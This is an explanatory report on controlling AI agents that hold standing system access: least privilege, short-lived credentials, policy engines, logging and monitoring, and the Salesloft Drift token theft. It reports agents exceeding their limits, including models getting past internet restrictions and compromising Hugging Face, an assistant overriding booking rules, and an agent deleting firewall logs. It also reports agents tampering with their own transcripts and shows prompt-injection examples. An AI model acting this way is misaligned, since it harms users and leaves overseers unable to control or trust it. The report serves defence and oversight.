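# Continuous monitoring, access limits and reporting duties for AI agents with standing system privileges

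## What standing access is and why it is watched

Organisations control who may use their computer systems by giving accounts permissions. A bank teller's account can open customer records, for example, and a database administrator's can alter or delete them. Many of these permissions last as long as the job does, so the people who hold them can do serious harm, on purpose or by mistake, without breaking in. Security staff have long dealt with this problem among employees and contractors. It now extends to AI agents, because many companies have given them lasting access to the same sensitive systems. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as running commands or querying a database.

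In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries tell organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. In practice, companies tend to grant broader access, largely for convenience. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio, interviewed in Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), says it is hard to define in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do. Companies therefore put off restricting the agent until they understand it better, and he says they rarely reach that point.

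### Insiders, credentials and standing access

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This definition excludes programs. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, but according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers only its use to deceive employees. Some practitioners want to define an insider as any person or program that an organisation has authorised to use its systems, because an agent with an administrator's permissions can do as much damage as an administrator.

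Few organisations treat AI agents as equivalent to human insiders. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 8,750 IT and security practitioners in 354 organisations for the security vendor DTEX, finishing in September 2025. Only 19% did so, according to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026). Every organisation in the sample had suffered at least one serious insider incident, so all of them had reason to consider the question.

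A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system which account is acting. People usually log in to their own accounts, but a program may use a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to any one person. Standing access is permission that stays in force whether or not a task currently needs it. The alternative is just-in-time access, which a system grants for one task and then withdraws automatically.

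Standing access can remain in place after the reason for granting it has ended. Rob Juncker of the email-security company Mimecast gives an example in TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*. An employee built an agent to gather research data and gave it their credentials. The agent copied the organisation's whole file store to an outside cloud account. When the employee left, nobody disabled the login, and the agent kept running. Security tools eventually detected it because the account was making more requests than a person could.

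Each of those requests came with a valid login. A credential shows which account is acting, but not who or what is using it or whether the use serves the purpose for which the organisation granted access. Gary Barlet, also of Illumio, makes the same distinction in FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*. He argues that authorisation determines whether an identity can reach a resource, but only its behaviour afterwards can show whether the activity makes sense.

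The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. The company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent relies on, gains the use of all the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The attack takes longer to discover because the audit log shows a trusted agent taking its usual kinds of actions. The agencies call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a party with few permissions gets a trusted program with many to act on its behalf.

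### Three sources of misuse

Misuse of valid access can come from intent, error, or takeover by an outsider. Among human insiders, error is the most expensive. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* puts the Ponemon figures for yearly cost per organisation at 10.3 million dollars for negligent or mistaken staff, 4.7 million for malicious staff, and 4.5 million for credential theft. These figures cover organisations that had already had an incident, so they show how costs divide among the three causes but not the risk at an average firm.

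The same division works for agents, with some adjustment. Error is the easiest to recognise. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Nobody had attacked the system or wished the other customer harm. In a higher-stakes hypothetical from the agencies' guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart.

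Intent is harder to define for a model. A harmful act can be treated as intentional if it serves a goal the agent is pursuing against its operator's wishes, and the agent may conceal what it is doing. The six agencies report that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including giving false information and hiding their capabilities. Intent and error overlap when an agent works around a restriction to finish its assigned task. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a severe case in which OpenAI models got past limits on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

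Attackers usually take over a human account by stealing its password. They can also steal an agent's keys, especially when several agents share one key or nobody ever changes it. But an agent has a second weakness, because it receives both its instructions and its data as text. Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a support ticket, can try to give it orders. This is called prompt injection, and the attacker needs no credential because the agent already has one. Juncker describes an email to Mimecast with hidden text asking AI tools to search the recipient's inbox for financial information and send it to an outside address.

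The person giving the orders may also work for the company. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee with no special privileges asks an update agent to install a security patch and, in the same message, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, and so carries out a human insider's intent without having any of its own.

The log entry for a deleted record may look the same whether the cause was an error, a takeover or the model's own goals. Identifying the cause matters because the remedies differ. After an error, the company corrects the agent's instructions or narrows its permissions. After a takeover, it has to replace the credentials and find out where the planted text came from. If the cause lies in the model's own goals, every other agent running on that model is also suspect.

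### A maintenance agent and a human administrator

Consider a company that uses an AI agent to maintain its production database, which holds the live data its services run on. The agent merges duplicate records, repairs damaged entries and removes data the company no longer needs. It runs 200 sessions a day, or 73,000 a year, and each session is one task from start to finish. Most tasks touch only a small part of the database, but the agent's service account has permanent write access to all of it, so the agent can change or delete any record at any hour.

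A human administrator could hold the same permission, but works at human speed and may have second thoughts or ask a colleague before running a destructive command. The agent can finish a job before anyone has looked at it, and the six agencies warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. It can also run in many copies at once. Ten administrators differ in temperament and history, so one person's grievance does not automatically spread to the rest, but copies of the maintenance agent share a model and a set of instructions, and a flaw in either is present in all of them. Copies can still respond to the same prompt with different actions on different occasions, so a clean test run is weak evidence about the next session.

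The copies may share a credential too. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran with sponsorship from the vendor Aembit. In the survey, 43% of organisations ran agents on shared or generic service accounts, 31% let them act under a human user's identity, and 36% gave an agent its own identity; respondents could report more than one arrangement. Some 68% could not very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), the survey questioned 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The sample is small, but the difficulty follows directly from sharing accounts. If the maintenance agent and two administrators all use one account, its log cannot show which of them deleted a table.

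Employers and governments assess people partly on evidence that doesn't exist for an agent. Continuous vetting, for example, runs automated record checks on people who hold a security clearance, but an agent has no debts, foreign travel or criminal record to check. An agent does have a transcript, the record of what it saw, wrote and did in one session. The transcript can include its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, and employers have no comparable record of a human administrator's deliberations.

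Full recording is possible in principle but uncommon. The agencies recommend logging an agent's prompts, tool calls, internal reasoning and actions, but they warn that these logs are very large, repetitive and loosely structured, and that some tools act beyond the reach of the monitoring system. They also advise checking an agent's stated intentions against its observed behaviour, which implies that its written reasoning cannot be assumed to be a true account. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), a vendor's survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, found that only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier.

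### Three controls and when they act

Organisations have three main controls over an insider with standing access, and each covers a different failure. Access limits cover permissions that go beyond the task. If the maintenance agent can write only to the table it is repairing, then an error, a hostile instruction or a bad goal can damage only that table, and nobody has to predict which of these will occur. The agent must still be able to change something to be useful, so monitoring covers misuse of the permissions it keeps. Reporting covers cases where someone has noticed a problem but the people who could act on it, or be harmed by it, have not heard about it.

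The timing of a check matters as much as its quality. Suppose the maintenance agent starts a session at 07:00 and at 07:04 writes a command to delete 40,000 customer records that it has wrongly classed as duplicates.

A blocking check must pass before the action goes ahead. The command may wait a second while a program examines it, or an hour until a person approves it. If the check fails, the command does not run and the records survive. But harmless commands have to wait too, and a false alarm stops legitimate work.

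After-the-fact monitoring examines actions soon after the agent has carried them out. Suppose a monitor, a program that flags activity that looks harmful or unauthorised, checks the transcript at 07:15, when the records have already been deleted. The company can still suspend the account, restore the data from a backup, and prevent the same mistake in the day's remaining sessions. If the session is still running, the company can also stop the remaining steps. This monitoring does not delay the agent's work, and it suits actions that the company can reverse. It does little to help once data has left the company's systems.

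Periodic review is a very slow way to catch the 07:04 command. A quarterly review might come as much as 90 days after the deletion, by which time the agent has run about 18,000 more sessions. Reviewers also often focus on permissions, such as whether the account still needs write access and who is responsible for it, and pay little attention to individual actions. Checking permissions can expose excessive access before anyone has misused it.

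### How common such agents are

Adoption of AI agents is highest among large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. At organisations with yearly revenue of at least a billion dollars, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures include many agents that have no access to anything sensitive.

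Nearly half of the respondents in the Ponemon survey reported minimal or no visibility into what agents were doing. Confidence is also a poor guide to actual visibility. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had discovered agents they did not know about within the past year. The Paypers describes it as an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The vendor Token Security commissioned it, and companies that sell agent security have an interest in alarming results. Respondents were also judging their own employers. Still, finding an unknown agent is a concrete event, which makes it harder to exaggerate than a feeling of unease.

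The evidence on standing access itself is thinner. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 94% of respondents were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but that 33% held agents to least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task requires. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Cequence, which sells security software, ran the survey with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. The 202 respondents were IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying agents or considering it (Lagonsin, 2026, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*). Only 34% of organisations checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted a specific action. In most of the others, the maintenance agent's 07:04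 command would have gone through because of a decision somebody made when setting up the account.

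## Limiting what an agent can reach

The 07:04 command could destroy 40,000 customer records because the maintenance agent's account can write to every table at any hour. Access limits make such a command fail, whatever prompted it. Least privilege limits what the agent can access, and just-in-time access limits how long it can access it. A company can apply one without the other, so a permission that lasts only a few minutes may still be far too broad.

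### One request from start to finish

Suppose the company starts granting the agent access one task at a time. At 07:00 a scheduler starts a session to merge duplicates among 500 customer records that an overnight job selected.

The agent starts the session by proving its identity. In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, six agencies, including CISA, advise giving each agent its own cryptographic key or certificate. They also recommend keeping a registry of known agents and denying access to any key not listed there. Once the agent has its own identity, its actions no longer appear in the log under an identity shared with two administrators. The identity check fails if someone steals the key, which is easier when the key never changes. The agencies also recommend that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. This check can catch a substituted program but not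 a prompt injection, because hostile text doesn't change the agent's code.

The session then requests permission to read and merge those 500 records for at most 30 minutes. If the agent wrote this request itself, a mistaken or hijacked agent could ask for the whole table, so the scheduler should set the scope from a task that a person has defined. Even then, the scope may be wrong, because the agent may need to see recent orders, which are in another table, to decide which of two duplicates to keep. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, but they leave the question open.

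Next, a policy engine compares the request with written rules and decides whether to grant it. A common design mistake is to make this decision once, when the agent starts up, and reuse the answer. In the agencies' hypothetical example, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to a support agent that looks up customers' account details. The agent keeps using its old approvals for account changes that should need a fresh check, and the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Making a new decision for each request closes this gap, but when the engine is down, the company must either let requests through unchecked or stop the work.

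If the engine approves, an issuing service creates a short-lived credential, usually a token, that covers only these records and operations and expires at 07:30. Anyone who copies the token may be able to use it until then. The agencies recommend requiring a fresh cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before every privileged call, so that a copied token alone isn't enough to make one.

At 07:04 the agent sends its command to delete 40,000 records. The database rejects it because the token doesn't cover deletion and the list contains only 500 records. The limit works only if the database enforces it or every route to the database passes through a gateway that does. If the agent's old password still works on a second route, the agent can bypass the new controls.

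When the session finishes at 07:06, the system withdraws the token. If that fails, the token still expires at 07:30. Revocation means withdrawing a credential early because something has gone wrong. It can take effect late, because many systems check a signed token without contacting the issuer and may accept a revoked token until it expires. Expiry can interrupt a merge halfway, so the database must either complete each merge or undo it.

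### The agent's permissions before and after

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every table in the production database | The 500 customer records on the task's list |
| Action | Read, change and delete | Read and merge, with the originals restorable for 30 days |
| Time | Permanent | Until the session ends, or 30 minutes at most |

The time limit protects an agent this busy less than it seems to. If each of the 200 daily sessions lasts six minutes and the system withdraws each token as soon as its session ends, tokens are live for a combined 20 hours a day. If the tokens instead run to their 30-minute limit, the total is 100 hours, or an average of about four live tokens at any moment. A thief who could copy tokens from the agent's machine would rarely have to wait long for one. Most of the protection comes from the limits on data and action, because a thief can use each stolen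 token to reach only 500 records and cannot permanently delete any of them.

If each session can alter 500 records, 200 sessions a day can alter 100,000 without any session exceeding its scope. A single flaw could affect every session, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total, set slightly above the agent's normal workload, and a person to investigate any excess.

### Allow, block or ask

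A policy engine can also check each action while the agent works and allow it, block it, or hold it until a person confirms it. For the maintenance agent, the rules might allow any read within the task's list and any merge of up to 50 records, hold larger merges for confirmation, and block permanent deletion. The engine has to count merged records across commands, or the agent could merge 500 records in ten batches of 50 without anyone's confirmation.

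The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes between deterministic and probabilistic controls. A deterministic control applies a fixed rule, such as a ban on deletion. A probabilistic control estimates whether something is harmful, for example by using a model trained on known attacks to score incoming text. The Forum recommends placing fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning, where text the agent reads cannot override them. It acknowledges that fixed rules alone may reduce the agent's usefulness too much, and suggests adding probabilistic controls. Fixed rules still have to be written carefully, because the system will enforce a mistaken permission as reliably as a correct one.

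CaMeL, a design that the Forum discusses, shows how much fixed rules can restrict an agent. It turns the user's command into a program in a restricted language, and a special interpreter runs that program while tracking where each piece of data came from. Text from an email can supply a value, such as a date, but cannot add a step to the program. If a policy forbids sending data from a confidential file to an outside address, the interpreter stops the action even if the model proposes it.

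In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested CaMeL, a defence that controls how data flows between an agent's tools. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and personal tasks such as handling email, banking and booking travel. Agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, a loss of about one-twelfth. That loss seems acceptable where a hijacked agent could move money, but too large where it could only misfile notes. The result is a rough guide to other systems, because the models date from 2025 and other access limits work differently. A database permission, for example, controls what an account can reach.

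### Separate duties and separate networks

Separation of duties splits a sensitive operation between parties so that none of them can complete it alone. In accounting, for example, the clerk who enters a payment doesn't approve it. The agencies suggest a similar split among agents, with one coordinating the work, one reading data and another making changes. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

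Requiring approval from several agents gives less protection if they all run on the same model, because a second copy of the maintenance agent may misread the same records in the same way, and text that hijacks one copy may hijack the other. The second check is more useful if it comes from a different model, a fixed rule or a person. Keeping agents away from their own logs is simpler and probably more dependable. The agencies advise denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it. Either measure would have stopped the update agent from deleting firewall logs at an employee's request.

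Network segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the connections between them. The maintenance agent needs to reach the database and the scheduler, but not payroll, the email server or the public internet. An attacker who takes over the agent can reach only the database and the scheduler without breaching something else.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, collect private data and send it out. One proposed rule for riskier uses would deny every agent at least one of the three. The maintenance agent has access to private data by definition. It also reads untrusted content, because customers type their own names and comments into the database and could type instructions there too. The company can therefore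 remove only the agent's ability to communicate externally, which it doesn't need for merging records. Network limits can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's models got past restrictions on internet access during internal testing.

### Borrowed accounts and unused permissions

Many organisations let an agent work through an employee's account because setting up a separate identity takes time. The agent can then do everything the account permits, including things the employee has never done. Suppose an administrator moved from payroll to the database team three years ago and nobody removed the old permissions. The administrator has no reason to open the payroll system and may have forgotten that the account still works there, but an agent using the account may find that access while looking for a way to finish its task.

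Unused permissions are common. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks* report found that accounts used only 1% of the cloud permissions they had been granted. Microsoft sold software for managing permissions at the time, and the figure predates the widespread use of agents. It also gives a trivial permission the same weight as permission to delete a database, and some unused permissions exist for rare emergencies. Even so, an agent that inherits a typical account probably gets far more permissions than its user would ever use.

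A better arrangement gives the agent its own identity and lets the user delegate a specific task to it. The agent may then do only what the user is allowed to do and the task requires. This also deals with the confused deputy problem, because the system checks the user's permissions as well as the agent's and so refuses requests like the one to clean up the firewall logs. Each request must therefore identify both the user and the agent. Booth and colleagues want to link agents to specific users in this way so that organisations can control delegation and keep someone accountable for what an agent does.

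In comments to NIST published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, industry coalitions ask for ways to let an agent act for a person without exposing that person's main credentials. Some products already offer partial solutions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers let users grant an agent one-time access to sensitive information, or run it in a "logged out" mode without the user's credentials. The Forum cautions that much depends on how carefully each company implements these controls.

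Delegation doesn't settle what happens when an agent combines data. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of information an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see it. For instance, an employee may be allowed to see the office calendar and the list of sick-leave dates, but not a table showing which colleagues have regular hospital appointments. If each source is checked separately, the agent could read both and produce that table.

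### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to potential customers on companies' websites. It connects to those companies' other systems, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep client records. Many of these connections use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another without the user's password. An OAuth access token often lasts only a short time, but the program can use a longer-lived refresh token to get new ones without anyone's involvement, which in effect gives it standing access.

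In 2025 attackers stole these tokens. Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, to investigate, and published the findings in its *Trust Center*. The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, from March to June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. The attackers wanted the access that the chat agent held, and nothing in the findings suggests that the agent itself misbehaved.

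Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the case, that the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. The data included customer accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases. The attackers then searched it for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which Google judged to be their main aim. On 9 August they also used tokens for the Drift Email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

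Neither Google's report nor Salesloft's says how many organisations were affected in total. Google's threat intelligence team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact, according to a later report in The Hacker News. The true number is probably between the two, since the larger figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing and the smaller one includes only those that came forward.

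On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft of data, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after confirming on 28 August that the attackers had those too, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. It also replaced the central keys behind its OAuth connections, which made all the affected tokens useless. Some customers had connected Drift to other companies' applications with their own API keys, which are passwords for programs. Salesloft could not disable those keys, so the customers had to revoke each one themselves in the other company's application.

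Shorter-lived tokens might not have stopped this theft, because attackers inside Drift's environment might have collected fresh ones. Narrower permissions would have helped more. A chat agent that talks to sales prospects has no obvious need to read support cases, where customers may have pasted passwords. Restricting where the tokens worked would also have helped. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of network addresses and that they should treat any other connection as suspect. If the connected systems had enforced that list, they would have rejected the stolen tokens when the attackers used them from other addresses. After the incident, Salesloft improved its logging, shortened sessions on its internal systems and cut privileges to the minimum each function needed.

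### What the guidance asks for

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use and many companies follow. Its control AC-6 requires least privilege, which means that users and processes acting on their behalf get only the access their tasks require. This covers today's AI agents, although the wording predates them. Additions to the control call for logging the use of privileged functions and reviewing permissions on a schedule.

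NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI. Its outline lists a separate volume on agents, covering both single agents and groups of them (NIST, 2026). NIST expects to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027. Until then, an organisation can apply AC-6 to an agent but must work out for itself what the agent's task requires.

NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a laboratory demonstration that would apply existing standards to agents inside a company. One candidate is SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems at once. It could help when an employee leaves but the agent they built keeps its login. The project would not initially cover agents from untrusted outside sources.

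The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", summarises the comments and invites more. In a post based on the responses, NIST notes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. That is partly encouraging, because organisations can begin with standards they already use. It also suggests that another standard won't be enough, since organisations have had decades to act on the existing ones.

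The agencies' May 2026 guidance recommends separate identities, a policy decision for each request, and just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions. It also lists credentials that expire when the job is complete among the basic security measures to have in place before deploying any agent. Organisations should extend an agent's access in stages and reduce it after failures.

The Frontier Model Forum agrees that agents' access should be restricted but gives more weight to usability. It calls permissions that last only for the duration of a task promising, particularly for higher-risk deployments, but notes that they suit recurring jobs poorly, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. The Forum's members sell agents, so they have a commercial reason to worry about friction, but the maintenance agent's 200 daily sessions show that the problem is real.

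The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed filings to NIST on securing agents and found that outside commenters repeatedly asked for much the same controls: a fixed policy layer, narrowly scoped credentials, least privilege and human oversight that varies with risk. The main disagreement is over which tasks agents should do. The six agencies would confine them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while NIST's possible test cases include agents that deploy software and agents that act on security data. A company that followed the agencies' advice literally would not run the maintenance agent on its production database.

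### Whether to abolish standing access

Some security practitioners want to eliminate standing access, a goal they call zero standing privileges. The case is strong for agents with broad power to change or delete data, because under permanent permission an error or an attacker can affect everything the account can reach. It is weaker for narrow, low-risk permissions that an agent uses all day. An agent that reads a public product catalogue every few minutes gains little from a new credential each time, and every extra step can fail. Even where removing standing access makes sense, four problems remain.

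If people have to grant the access, the first problem is approval fatigue. At two minutes for each of the 200 daily sessions, approvals would take one employee six hours and 40 minutes a day. Few people would examine the last request as carefully as the first. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users may ignore requests or click through them, which creates an illusion of oversight. If a policy engine grants routine requests and sends only one in twenty to the employee, reviewing those ten takes 20 minutes a day.

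Tighter limits can also reduce how often an agent asks for permission. In an October 2025 post about its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that running the agent in a sandbox, a confined environment with restricted access to files and the network, cut permission prompts in internal use by 84%. The agent needed to ask less often because fewer of its actions could cause harm. The figure doesn't show whether users judged the remaining prompts any better.

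If a single fault disables both the database and the policy engine, nobody can obtain a just-in-time credential to repair either. Organisations commonly keep an emergency account for such cases, with its password in secure storage and an alarm that sounds whenever someone logs in. This standing access is worth keeping, but the company should reserve it for people and change the password after each use. An agent that could use the emergency account whenever its normal request failed would have a permanent way around the policy engine.

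The service that issues credentials is harder to restrict, because it must always be able to create them. Removing standing access from every agent therefore concentrates power in the issuer and in whoever can change its rules. A breach of the issuer can be very serious. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and reach the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Drift theft was similar, because one supplier's cloud environment held the tokens for many customers. The concentration is still usually worthwhile, because a company can guard one issuer more closely than hundreds of scattered passwords. The company should keep the issuer on a separate network, require two people to change its rules, and give no agent control over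 it.

Finally, access limits cannot prevent harm from actions they permit. Suppose the overnight list includes 40 pairs of fathers and sons who share a name and an address, and the maintenance agent merges each pair into one customer. All 80 records are on the list, merging is the agent's task, and its token is only a few minutes old. Since the merges cover more than 50 records, the policy engine requires confirmation from a person, who approves them because the matching names and addresses look like duplicates. The originals can be restored for 30 days, so the company can undo the damage, but only if someone reviews the agent's work and notices the mistake in time.

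## How behaviour is recorded and scored

The company can undo the mistaken merges only if it knows which fathers' and sons' records the maintenance agent combined. A good log entry for a merge identifies the account that acted, the person or task it acted for, the records it changed and the result. An investigator can use these entries to list every merge in the session and reverse the mistaken ones. Monitoring also depends on them, because a monitor cannot score an unrecorded action.

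### What the record should contain

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log the prompts, tool calls and reasoning that the six agencies recommend recording, along with the outcome of each action and the plans an agent rejected. The reasoning would help in the case of the fathers and sons whose records were merged. If the agent wrote that it treated a matching name and address as proof of a duplicate, the company could search earlier sessions for merges made on the same grounds.

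Logs become harder to follow when an agent starts other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. Suppose the maintenance agent uses one sub-agent to compare addresses and another to merge records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that every call to a sub-agent be logged with the identities of both agents, the time, the permissions used, the outcome, and identifiers for the parent task and the overall job. An investigator could use those identifiers to trace any merge back to the scheduler's 07:00 request.

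*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one agent hands a task to another, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log contains the call but not the agent that started the task. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions whose whole chain of responsibility an investigator can recover. If a company can trace 450 of 500 merges to a scheduled job, that share is 90%, and nobody can tell whether the other 50 were unauthorised or just badly logged.

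*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for cases where each call carries a valid identity but nobody can connect it to a task that a person authorised. This can happen when different systems log events in different formats, when an agent in the middle of the chain drops or shortens the original instruction, or when someone deletes one of the logs before the investigation.

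*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that audit logs and traces of cause and effect do not always contain enough information to work out which actions belonged to one delegation, because a delegation can outlast any single run. For instance, an employee might authorise an agent on Monday to tidy a shared folder, and a new upload might trigger another run on Thursday. The trace of Thursday's run starts with the upload and does not record Monday's permission.

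The company therefore has to attach this information when the agent acts. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, requires every entry to record on whose authority the agent acted, which agent planned the action, which agent carried it out, what tool and authorisation it used, and which rules the system checked. It warns that a summary such as "the agent decided X" hides whether the decision was the agent's own or one that somebody delegated to it.

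Shared accounts cause the same loss in a simpler way. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log a call that an agent makes on a user's behalf exactly as if the user had made it. This makes both investigation and scoring harder. If the maintenance agent shares its account with two administrators, a monitor cannot apply a rule meant only for the agent, and any baseline it builds of normal behaviour combines the activity of all three.

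### Gaps in the record

Even a well-designed log can miss activity. Charnock and colleagues describe a March 2026 assessment at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the company's internal monitoring missed sub-agent calls entirely. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later investigated how OpenAI's models had compromised Hugging Face. The two groups estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because computing environments had reset or sessions had ended early. They also found that agents had tampered with the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

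These gaps limit every scoring method. Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor examines, and the catch rate is the share of harmful cases it flags among those it examines. A monitor with 90% coverage and an 80% catch rate finds 72% of harmful cases if they are spread evenly across all activity. But a session that crashes or ends early is more likely than most to contain something unusual, so the unexamined 10% of activity could contain well over 10% of the harm.

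Transcripts need an independent check. The database can keep its own log of every change in a place the agent cannot write to, and the company can automatically compare that log with the transcript. A merge that appears in the log but not in the transcript is worth investigating, whatever the agent was doing.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks whether a single event, or a count of events, matches a set condition. For the maintenance agent, the company might want an alert whenever the account opens payroll, tries to delete anything permanently, or connects from an unfamiliar address. Such rules take little computing power and are easy to explain, and, as with fixed access limits, hostile text cannot override them.

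Rules detect only behaviour that someone anticipated when writing them. No rule about volumes or destinations would catch the merged records of fathers and sons, because every merge was of a permitted kind and size. Rules also match much harmless activity. For example, an administrator repairing a broken server late at night may do many of the same things as an intruder.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

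A statistical baseline scores new activity by how far it departs from past activity. Employers have long used baselines to monitor staff. If a sales manager usually opens 40 client files a day and opens 3,000 in the week before resigning, the baseline detects the change even if no one has written a rule about client files.

The typical failure in scoring is to flag unusual behaviour, which is often harmless, and to miss harmful behaviour that has become routine. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) points out that rules and baselines detect abrupt changes well but may lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists, because the baseline gradually absorbs it. If a program copies a few files every night from its first week, that copying can become part of the baseline.

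*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several methods on the same data. The data came from a simulated company with 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and 415,040 events a day. Canale inserted 26 types of attack.

| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that match known bad patterns | 4,640 | 73% |
| Fixed rules with context and learned exceptions | 62 | 60% |
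| Statistical baselines | 317 | 56% |
| Weak signals added up for each person, device or service | 11 | 63% |

The simple rules found the most attacks but produced far more alarms than any team could read. The last method found nearly as many attacks with 11 false alarms a day, because it gave less weight to rules that fire often and raised an alert only when enough evidence had built up about one person, device or service. This method again depends on attribution, since nobody can add up the evidence about an agent that shares its account.

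The baselines had only a 12-hour warm-up to learn what was normal, which probably put them at a disadvantage. All the results come from a company whose logs are unusually complete. When Canale ran the methods on real login records from a single source, the methods found the known intruders only once within a limit of ten false alarms a day.

### Why baselines fit agents badly

An agent's work can change overnight, whereas an employee's job usually changes slowly enough that last month is a fair guide to this month. On Monday the maintenance agent merges duplicates, and on Tuesday the company sets it to archive five years of old orders. Its reads, writes and working hours all change at once, for a legitimate reason that isn't recorded in the baseline.

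A change of model is harder to deal with, because the task stays the same. Suppose the company moves the agent to a newer model that looks up each customer's recent orders before merging anything. This sensible precaution triples the number of records the agent reads in all 200 daily sessions, so every session scores as abnormal against the baseline. The company can discard the old history and learn a new baseline, but it will have no reliable standard for a few weeks. If the new model misbehaves from its first day, the misbehaviour will become part of the new baseline and score as normal.

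The company can reduce the problem by keeping a separate baseline for each type of task and each model version, and by running a new model on a fixed set of old tasks before release to see how its behaviour differs. It can also choose measures that stay valid when the workload changes, such as the share of reads that fall outside the task's list. An agent that does one narrow job on one model for a year may be easier to baseline than a person, since it has no holidays, moods or new responsibilities.

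### Detecting slow misuse

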